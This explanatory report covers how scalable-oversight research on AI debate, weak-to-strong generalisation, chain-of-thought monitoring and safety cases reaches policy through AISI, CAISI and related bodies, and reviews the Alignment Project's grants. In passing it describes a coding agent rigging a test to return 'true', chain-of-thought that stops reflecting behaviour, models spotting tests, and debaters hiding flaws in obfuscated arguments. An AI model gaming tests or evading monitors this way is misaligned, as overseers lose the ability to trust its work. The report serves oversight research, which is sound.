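# How AI safety institutes and international scientific reports carry oversight research into policy

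## Oversight research, regulatory expectations and the bodies between them

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Most of it is published in technical papers from universities, AI companies and a few non-profits. Officials who want to set expectations for AI developers seldom work directly from those papers. They rely on intermediaries that select, summarise or endorse research for governments but do not make law. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an international network of similar institutes, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus.

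### Approving code that nobody has read

Suppose an engineer asks an AI coding agent to rework how an online shop pays refunds. By the afternoon, the agent has returned 14,000 changed lines, with tests that all pass, and the engineer must approve or reject all of them together. Reading them carefully, at 300 lines an hour, would take more than 46 hours. The passing tests are less reassuring than they look, because the agent also wrote the tests and may have written ones that cannot fail. The engineer can approve the changes on trust, read a sample, or ask a second AI to review them, though somebody would then have to check the second AI's work.

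*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI already writes 75% or more of their new code. It also quotes an OpenAI researcher who sees no choice but to have one copy of a model read what another copy produced.

The standard definitions describe two different problems. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote about making good use of limited human oversight in training. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues wrote about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The engineer with the refund code faces the first problem, because she could understand any single function but lacks the time to review them all. A mathematician given a proof that no human could follow in a year faces the second. Bodkin and colleagues argue that there will be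 too much AI output to review long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

### Three methods, and the safety case

In debate, two copies of an AI model take turns arguing opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do, and training rewards the copy the judge picks. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). In the refund case, one copy would defend the change while the other looked for the function that pays a customer twice, so the engineer would need to read only the disputed function. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In the idealised mathematics, a judge who could otherwise verify only short proofs (the class NP) can settle a much larger class of questions (PSPACE) if both debaters play perfectly, which real models do not. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues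 at Google DeepMind tested debate in 2024 with weaker models as judges, it beat unaided judging where the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but results were mixed elsewhere.

Weak-to-strong generalisation means training a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels and measuring how far it surpasses that supervisor. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experiment in 2023, with a small model standing in for the human and a large one for the future system. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

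(student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (score of the strong model trained on correct labels − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60 and the strong model could reach 90, a student that scores 80 has recovered two thirds of the gap. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap under a supervisor of about GPT-2's ability when an added training term let it rely on its own confident answers. It did far worse on the human preference data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, which is closer to the problem people want solved.

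In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or, more often, another model reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, looking for bad intentions or errors. For example, an agent that cannot get a refund test to pass may write that it will make the test return "true". A monitor can catch that sentence far more easily than the altered line of code among 14,000 others. The method works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and training can cause the two to diverge.

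Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Companies publish selectively, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that none do. The statement is also more accurate for debate than for chain-of-thought monitoring, which OpenAI has run on its own models during training. Bodkin and colleagues favour comprehension audits over scalable oversight, which tries to make a reviewer's limited understanding cover more output. Independent auditors would question engineers about work they have approved, and the engineers would have to answer without AI help. If nobody responsible understood the work, the auditors would halt it until someone did.

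Any of these methods can provide evidence for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British offshore oil operators have had to write safety cases since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform fire. The writer starts from a top claim ("this coding agent, with these permissions, will not cause serious losses at this company"), breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. A debate experiment might support the smaller claim that reviewers catch most sabotage. The writer must also argue that reviewers will do as well on the company's real code as on the experiment's test problems, which is usually the hard part. Tomek Korbak and colleagues have outlined how a safety case might work for AI control, meaning safeguards designed to hold even if the model is trying to subvert them. According to Bodkin and colleagues, nobody has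 yet demonstrated such a case.

### From a finding to a rule

A regulatory expectation is what an authority expects a developer to do, as set out in a statute, code, standard or official guidance. Roughly seven steps separate a research finding from an expectation with legal force.

| Step | What happens | What a developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Research priority | A funder or expert group names a question as worth working on | Nothing |
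| Summary | Scientists set out for officials what the studies found | Nothing |
| Guidance | A public body recommends a practice | Nothing in law, though customers and ministers may ask why it was ignored |
| Voluntary standard | Experts and companies agree on a technical practice | Nothing, unless a law, contract or purchaser refers to the standard |
| Code of practice | An authority accepts a set of measures as one way to meet a legal duty | Carry out the measures after signing, or show another way of meeting the duty |
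| Statute | A legislature lays down the duty | Comply, often with wide room to choose how |
| Enforcement | A regulator investigates, orders changes or imposes fines | Answer, correct the fault, or pay |

Events do not always follow the order in the table. In the European Union, the AI Act became law in 2024, a year before the appearance of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. A standard can also spread without a law requiring it. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that its auditors check whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand what they are building.

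Findings can stall at any step. In 2026, US banking regulators revised their long-standing guidance on how banks should check their mathematical models, but they excluded generative and agentic AI, saying such models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

Findings also lose detail as they move from research into summaries and law. A hypothetical study might show that AI critics helped professional programmers find planted faults in Python programs of up to 2,000 lines. A summary might reduce this to "AI critics can help reviewers", and a statute to "effective human oversight". Article 14 of the AI Act is similarly imprecise. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do, but, as Bodkin and colleagues note, it does not specify well how much understanding is enough.

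### The bodies in between

The UK government founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team when it was renamed, which the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presented as a partnership with the Home Office. In July 2026 the government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office and divided the functions of its former parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, among other departments (UK government, *Machinery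 of Government changes*).

AISI has over 100 technical staff but no power over the companies whose models it tests. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that AISI is not a regulator and that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) also says that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on goodwill. In Britain, research findings can therefore currently lead to guidance and voluntary standards, but not to binding rules. That may change. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of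 AI*, Narayan (2026), then AI minister, promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and gave AISI a significant part in shaping technical standards.

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The project has no legal status separate from AISI. It influences developers through the research it funds and the people who later read that research.

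The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Carvao (2025) read the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the office would focus more on AI's commercial potential while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities.

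The centre's name changed a second time in 2026, when President Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI" in December, and NIST still lists one of the centre's assessments under the initials CAISI.

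The centre depends on developers' consent. NIST has asked it to make voluntary agreements with them, lead unclassified evaluations, write guidelines and help industry draw up voluntary standards. In evaluations bearing on national security, it is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons. NIST's list of tasks does not name scalable oversight. It does include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The centre therefore helps to write technical practice and is also expected to resist some of the foreign rules that might make that practice binding.

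The international network grew out of a statement of intent that governments released at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and its members launched it in San Francisco that November. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations" that help governments to understand risks and suggest solutions. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Network produces shared advice, such as the best-practice document behind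 the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, but it cannot order developers or member governments to follow it.

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) also originated at Bletchley, where governments asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila provide the secretariat. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with full discretion over its content and made no specific policy recommendations. The Report places no obligations on developers or governments, including the thirty or more governments that nominated members of its advisory panel.

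The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a conference of researchers that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025, and it has no permanent institution behind it. It lists problems that it says rival countries and companies have reason to work on together. It covers only the first of the seven steps.

### What makes advice count

None of these bodies can order a developer to do anything, so they have an effect only when others choose to rely on them. *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (David Cash and colleagues, 2003) examines when that happens by comparing cases from environmental and agricultural policy, such as El Niño forecasting. Science tended to influence decisions when the people involved saw it as relevant to the choice in front of them (salience), trustworthy as science (credibility), and fair in how it treated their values and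 interests (legitimacy). Cash and colleagues also found that efforts to strengthen one of these can weaken another. The Report may face this trade-off, since recommending nothing makes it look fair to thirty governments with different politics but less useful to an official who has to draft a rule. A farmer finds out within a season whether a forecast was any good, but nobody gets such quick feedback on a method for supervising AI systems that do not exist yet, so credibility may be harder to earn here than in the cases they studied.

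David Guston, one of Cash's co-authors, had already called organisations that do this work boundary organisations. As he described it in 2001, a boundary organisation sits between science and politics, employs or involves people from both, and answers separately to each. It also produces things that both sides can use for their own purposes. A safety case could be one of these, since a researcher can challenge its evidence and an official can ask whether its conclusion is good enough. AISI fits the description fairly well, because it answers to ministers and the research community judges its papers. CAISI fits less well, because its duty to defend American industry abroad makes it more accountable to the political side.

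A body can be useful to both sides without changing what a developer does. Five questions distinguish the stages between being useful and bringing about that change, and they can be asked of each body in turn.

1. Does it choose oversight work by stated criteria? A published call that names topics and explains how reviewers will score proposals would count. A list of winners would not, since nobody outside could tell why debate got money and some rival method did not.

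2. Does it report results with their limits? For an oversight experiment these include the task, the gap in ability between supervisor and system, and the conditions under which the method failed.

3. Does it ever say that a method is good enough to be expected? Calling a method "promising" falls short of this, because a developer can agree and carry on as before. A body can also say the reverse. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), it told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

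4. Does any rule rely on that statement? A citation or borrowed wording is good evidence. Mere resemblance is weaker, because the drafters may have gone to the original papers or taken the idea from a company's own policy.

5. Did a developer act differently as a result? This is the hardest to establish. AI companies produce much of the oversight research themselves, so a company that follows a recommendation may only be continuing what its own staff had already begun.

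## How the Alignment Project chooses what to fund

The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project to applications on 30 July 2025. Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend, and scalable oversight is one branch of it. AISI published its topics, selection criteria and timetable with the call, so outsiders can work out most of how it chose what to fund.

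The fund started with a little over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists backers including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the British research funders UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, and private funders such as Schmidt Sciences. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits for experiments too large for most universities, and private investors offered venture capital to start-ups. Seven outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser, advised on direction.

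### The research areas

AISI posed two questions in an overview for researchers, *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*. How can people prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when the systems attempt them? And how can people design systems that do not attempt them? In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* it divided the work into eleven areas, running roughly from theory to experiment:

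- information theory and cryptography
- computational complexity theory
- economic theory and game theory
- probabilistic methods
- learning theory
- evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
- cognitive science
- interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model
- benchmark design and evaluation
- methods for post-training and elicitation
- AI control

The headings are mostly academic disciplines because AISI wanted to attract people who had never worked on AI safety. A cryptographer could go straight to the cryptography questions.

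Scalable oversight appears under several headings but doesn't have its own. AISI acknowledged in the overview that many of the alignment questions concerned scalable oversight and debate. It attributed this to its own teams' and collaborators' work, and asked readers not to treat the extra detail as a ranking. Oversight is also one of the two parts of the benchmark area, where The Alignment Project sought tests of AI performance on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate. The theory of debate belongs mainly under computational complexity because its central question is what a judge with little computing power can determine.

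Debate also shows why a funder interested in oversight might pay for learning theory. The mathematical results describe an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by switching, but training may never reach it. Resolution, a non-profit that AISI researchers helped to found in 2026, calls a method like debate useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them. Whether training can reach them depends on how neural networks learn, so a better proof about debate would not settle the question.

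At least five of the eleven areas are branches of theory. AISI chose areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. In statements published by AISI, two of its advisers, Goldwasser and the Boston University computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, supported theoretical work as a way to seek provable guarantees. Lincoln argues that a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure. Training rewards whatever scores well, so it tends to find any loophole in a supervision method, including those that a finite set of experiments missed. A proof would cover all of them, but only under assumptions that real neural networks may not satisfy.

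### Who could apply, and how reviewers judged them

Universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation, which ruled out most doctoral students. AISI offered to pair independent researchers with a host. Universities received grants, while companies could expect investment in return for equity. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI set typical funding at £50,000 to £1 million per project and listed five criteria.

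| Criterion | What applicants had to show | Mention of policy use |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem within the Project's aims | "actionable insights for policymakers and practitioners", as one of three possible contributions |
| Feasibility | Clear objectives and methods, with a realistic budget and timeline | None |
| Innovation | New ideas that go beyond incremental improvement | None |
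| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a plan for getting findings to those who could use them | "industry or regulatory needs" |
| Capacity | A team with the right expertise and a justified request for resources | None |

Policymakers and regulators appear twice in the five criteria, each time alongside an alternative. A proposal could be relevant because it filled a gap in knowledge, and actionable because a company might use the result. For example, a complexity theorist might hope to prove that a judge can settle disputes about long computer programs by reading only a few lines of each. She could promise a paper, a conference talk and a possible use in training, and meet all five criteria without giving regulators much thought.

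Applicants had to pass every criterion, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), so reviewers should have rejected a scientifically strong proposal that had no plan for getting its findings used. When asked how the Project would make its outputs practical for regulators and accessible to the public, the Institute pointed to the actionability criterion and offered no specific measures on accessibility.

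Alignment Project grantees may deliver papers, code, simulations, experiments, services or prototypes. At the end they must submit a report on their findings, which the Project team checks against what they agreed to do. AISI does not require a policy brief, a draft standard or a safety case, and grantees may not spend the money on lobbying. A regulator might still find some of the results useful, particularly a test for a known weakness in an oversight method. The Project holds a free worldwide licence to use whatever grantees develop, and can pass it on to others.

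Findings may be more likely to reach officials through AISI's staff. Each grantee has a research sponsor, an expert who advises on the work and typically has a monthly call with the team. A sponsor who learned that a debate protocol fails on long programs could, that same week, tell a colleague who was drafting advice for ministers. Geoffrey Irving, a co-inventor of debate who was AISI's chief scientist when the Project began, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he had often seen technical research inform important policy choices, much of it behind the scenes. This is plausible given his position, but it also means that people outside government can't easily check whether a particular grant had any effect.

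### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It therefore funded at most 7.5% of all applications and 59% of those shortlisted. The funded projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

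Most applicants were rejected at the first stage, based on a short form. It allowed 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget, along with up to five earlier pieces of research. Eight hundred full-length forms would total 960,000 words. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had allowed one week for the whole assessment, from 10 to 17 September. If it kept to that schedule, reviewers had little time to consider unfamiliar ideas from people they didn't know, though AISI had invited such applications by recruiting outside the field. The first-stage reviewers were the research sponsors, and Irving (2025) described reviewing the applications together with AISI's alignment team. A small group whose specialities included debate therefore had a large say in who went forward.

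Shortlisted applicants then spent three or four weeks with a sponsor, who helped them refine their question, method and budget. AISI kept sponsors off the final panel to avoid what it called "advocacy bias". Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and each funder in the coalition could also score them by its own criteria. The five published criteria therefore describe what an applicant needed to win, but may not fully explain why one shortlisted project beat another.

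AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, although it will consider an advance in exceptional cases. Grantees can ask for cloud credits, or for dedicated hardware if their work needs extra security. AISI recommended that projects last between six months and two years.

### What happened to the £27 million

AISI had planned to announce its decisions by 19 November 2025. On 27 November Irving was still appealing for donors, because about 100 proposals looked very promising and the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. The awards came in February 2026, together with about £12 million in new money, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and several private funders also joined. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant paid for more of the proposals already under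 review and had no influence on the selection.

The AI Security Institute has described the resulting £27 million in two incompatible ways. In February it called the sum the "total funding available". By August, *The Alignment Project*, the Project's home page, stated that "over £27 million were awarded to over 60 projects". Neither statement comes with a breakdown by grant. If all the money went to 60 projects, the average award was £450,000, which is well within the advertised range.

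Irving's appeal suggests a lower figure. If £15 million plus a gap of £13 million to £17 million would have covered about 100 proposals, the average proposal cost between £280,000 and £320,000. Sixty proposals at that average would cost £17 million to £19 million. This estimate is rough, since the winners may have asked for more than the average, and the headline total may include computing credits and venture capital. Still, it fits the February wording better, and it is safer to treat £27 million as the size of the fund than as the amount researchers received.

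### How much of it pays for oversight research

AISI described three of the grants when it announced the awards, and universities and institutes have publicised others. Stanford's department of management science and engineering reported two grants to its faculty in *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen won support for five full-time researchers over two years (ELLIS Institute, 2026). The Toulouse School of Economics announced a grant to two economists in *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

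| Grant | Question | Bearing on scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | Can one AI component check what another proposes, in language people can inspect? | Direct |
| Mechanism and information design (Yale, MIT) | Which rules, incentives and limits on memory keep an AI system in line? | Close: economic theory of supervision |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences (Stanford) | What data do agents need to reflect honest human preferences? | Close: reliability of human judgements |
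| Designing Human–AI Interactions (Toulouse, Northwestern) | How should people and AI systems interact when their aims may differ? | Partial: economics |
| Test awareness (ELLIS Institute) | Can models tell when somebody is testing them? | Indirect: evaluation |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment (Stanford) | How can training produce a catastrophically misaligned system? | Little: theory of training |
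| Precision optimisation (Stanford) | Can developers predict which solution training will settle on? | Little: theory of training |

At most three of these seven grants concern oversight, and none is mainly about debate or interpretability. Seven grants are too few to show each topic's share of all sixty, particularly as AISI picked its three to illustrate the portfolio's range. But they do suggest that the oversight work is more varied than one might expect from the research agenda's emphasis on debate.

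LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is trying to build Scientist AI, a system whose reasoning people can check. One component proposes hypotheses and another verifies them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. LawZero trains the verifier to have as little agency as possible, because a verifier with its own aims might have reasons to deceive. A further component tracks where each piece of web data came from and how far to trust it. If a seller's website stated that a pill cures migraine, the system would ideally record this as the seller's claim rather than as fact. Resolution lists Scientist AI under scalable oversight, alongside debate. As with chain-of-thought monitoring, the written exchange may not reflect what either component is computing.

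Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design to AI systems. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested parties behave as the designer wants. In a textbook example, a sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them. Bergemann and Morris are modelling how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time. They are also studying memory, because a designer can make an AI system forget, while an employer can't do this to an employee. For instance, an overseer might erase an agent's record of which answers people had checked, so that it couldn't learn when it could cut corners without being caught.

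The Stanford project on preferences, led by John Duchi with Ramesh Johari and Benjamin Van Roy, studies what data would let agents reflect people's honest preferences. Developers commonly train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. People do not always choose the answer they would endorse after more thought, and a model trained on choices swayed by haste or flattery learns to produce answers that elicit such choices. The research also matters for debate, because a debate ends with a judge's choice.

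The Yale–MIT project appears to have produced a paper already. In September 2026, Bergemann and Morris released *Mechanism design for alignment and control* with Andrew Koh, and its title is nearly the same as the grant's. It is too early to expect much from most projects, since AISI announced the awards in February and some grants run for two years. In August, the Project's home page listed the number of awards but no findings from them.

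Attributing results to the Project will need care, because its backers also pay for oversight research separately. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) acknowledges funding from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources and collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute. Both belong to the Alignment Project's coalition, but the acknowledgement does not mention the Project.

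### The second round that did not open

When AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. Its *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. By August, AISI had announced on the Project's home page, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

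Between March and August, the Project lost several members of the AISI alignment team, which had run it. In June, Resolution announced that its founders included Irving and two others from the team, and that more of the team would join them. Irving gave family reasons for leaving London and said he would remain an adviser to AISI. The government also moved the institute to the Cabinet Office in July. Either change could have delayed a new round. A lack of money could have too, since a second round would have needed new donors if AISI had in fact awarded the whole £27 million. Nobody involved has publicly said which of these mattered, if any did.

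The AI Security Institute (AISI) had not named a successor to the Alignment Project by August. AISI's *Grants* describes two other schemes, but both are older. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers up to £200,000 per project for work on AI safety and security, including misuse and cyber-attacks. The Systemic Safety Grants support 20 projects on risks to infrastructure and society. Resolution has said that it may pass money on to other groups in future, but it plans to concentrate on its own research.

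### Whether AISI should fund research at all

The case for a public fund is that AI companies leave some safety research undone. OpenAI argues that companies are better placed to do research that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing, while outside teams can pursue theoretical ideas that fit no company's roadmap. Such ideas would matter most if today's dominant methods stopped working on more capable systems. Irving came to a similar view. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls that when he left Google DeepMind, he believed the safety research he cared about belonged mostly inside AI companies. He now calls that "a bad take" and thinks that company culture and a degree of groupthink keep their safety work within a narrow range. Both had an interest in reaching this conclusion, since OpenAI was explaining its own donation and Irving was about to start an independent research organisation.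 But OpenAI was also admitting to gaps in its own research, which a company has little reason to invent.

Money for this work was scarce when the Project began. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder and Transformer's main backer, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Project started with £15 million (about $20 million). ARIA had already committed £59 million to a larger public effort, Safeguarded AI.

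Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should avoid becoming a research funder. They do not dispute the value of the research, but they consider technical staff the institute's most critical asset and want it to use them where it can add something unique. The Alignment Project made heavy demands on these staff. They read hundreds of applications and helped rewrite about a hundred proposals, and monthly calls for all 60 grants would add about 720 calls a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI develop research agendas with ARIA, which already has the staff and procedures to run large programmes. AISI would then probably lose some of its regular contact with grantees, which is the Project's most direct link between the research and government.

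Private funding has made theory-led alignment research harder to call neglected than it was in July 2025. Resolution, a new organisation, reported a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's entire £27 million fund, which is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its donation. The case for public money now depends more on spreading it among many independent teams and on having officials who hear what those teams find.

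## How AISI turns oversight papers into safety arguments

While the Alignment Project paid outsiders for new results, AISI's own staff wrote safety case sketches to work out what such results could prove. A sketch outlines the argument a developer might one day make that a system is safe, and marks where evidence is missing. AISI researchers had already sketched arguments that a model is too weak to do serious harm, and that safeguards would hold against a hostile model. In May 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) attempted a harder argument, that a system able to cause serious harm would not do so. The argument relies on debate, which researchers had by then studied for seven years, in both theory and experiments.

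### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set precise rules for a debate between two AI agents. Both agents state an answer before the argument begins, the number of statements is limited, and the judge picks whoever gave the most true and useful information. Developers do not need to run debates after training. The three researchers hope that an agent used to facing a skilled opponent will give the honest answer straight away.

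In the paper's example, two debaters advise a traveller on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The full case for either destination is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single path through it. But strong debaters choose the path where their opponent is weakest, so the judge can learn something about the whole tree from the result. Similarly, a beginner can watch one game between two Go professionals and count the score to learn which is probably better.

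Irving and colleagues hoped that lies are easier to expose than to defend, but they treated this as an empirical question whose answer might differ between settings.

Their analogy from complexity theory, which takes a judge from short proofs (NP) to PSPACE, builds up one move at a time. Replace the human judge with a program, H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can settle the questions in the class P. If a model may hand it one supporting argument, it can settle those in NP. If an opponent may reply, H can settle questions of the form "is there an argument that survives every reply?" Each further round adds a layer:

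∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

In words, Alice has an opening x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer (x₂), and so on until H accepts her side of question q. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, the method can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. Alice states a total and how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

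### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob could point to the false half because the theory gave both debaters unlimited computing power. Real models don't have that, and in 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick mathematical test tells Bob the number is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. With four digits, he can search until he finds 89 × 97. If the number had 600 digits, he would have no practical way to find the factors, and much of the world's encryption depends on that difficulty. He would know that one of Alice's assertions was false but not which one, so he would probably challenge a true one and lose.

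Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arose without prompting in experiments, so it isn't only a theoretical concern. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras found one way around it in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Their protocol lets an honest debater with limited computing power win, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. The coding model would have to explain in advance why every piece of the engineer's 14,000 lines of refund code works.

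In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) brought back the shortcut of following one path and gave the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down in turn, and if she named the right direction, she earns a reward proportional to Bob's error. At the last level, a person's judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

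Suppose Alice hides a flaw in one of ten subclaims so well that she can't find it herself. Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Any subclaim Alice challenges is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she repeats this one level down, the estimate is off by about one point, so she gains almost nothing by obfuscating. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice can't reliably fault, using not much more computing power than she does.

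The drawback is that an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. A claim that most studies support a drug is fairly stable if two thirds of them do, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. A proof with 100 steps that must all hold is much less stable. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the whole proof has only a 37% chance of being right. Alice loses when she can't find a stable argument, even if her answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as an error on the safe side.

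The guarantee may be hard to use in practice. The bound on Bob's computing includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level, so the factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The average reward that the theorem guarantees to an honest Alice also shrinks as arguments get deeper. With the stability of the drug example and five levels of argument, it is 1/4,096 on a scale from −1 to 1, and training would have to distinguish that from noise.

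Some theorists have since tried to do without the second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols in which a single prover convinces a much weaker verifier that can consult human judgement. If these protocols prove practical, AISI's sketch could still apply, because Buhl and colleagues designed its structure to work with other protocols.

### What the experiments found

In the first debate experiment, Irving and colleagues had two agents look at a handwritten digit and reveal it pixel by pixel to a simple classifier, which acted as judge. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels the debaters chose. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The debaters could not forge pixels, and Irving and colleagues noted that debate fails if agents can lie about the evidence itself.

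Later experiments used long stories that the debaters could read and quote but the judge could not see. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people play every role. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker models 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The usual way of working with a chatbot therefore resembles consultancy, which led to less accurate judgments than debate in the 2023 experiment.

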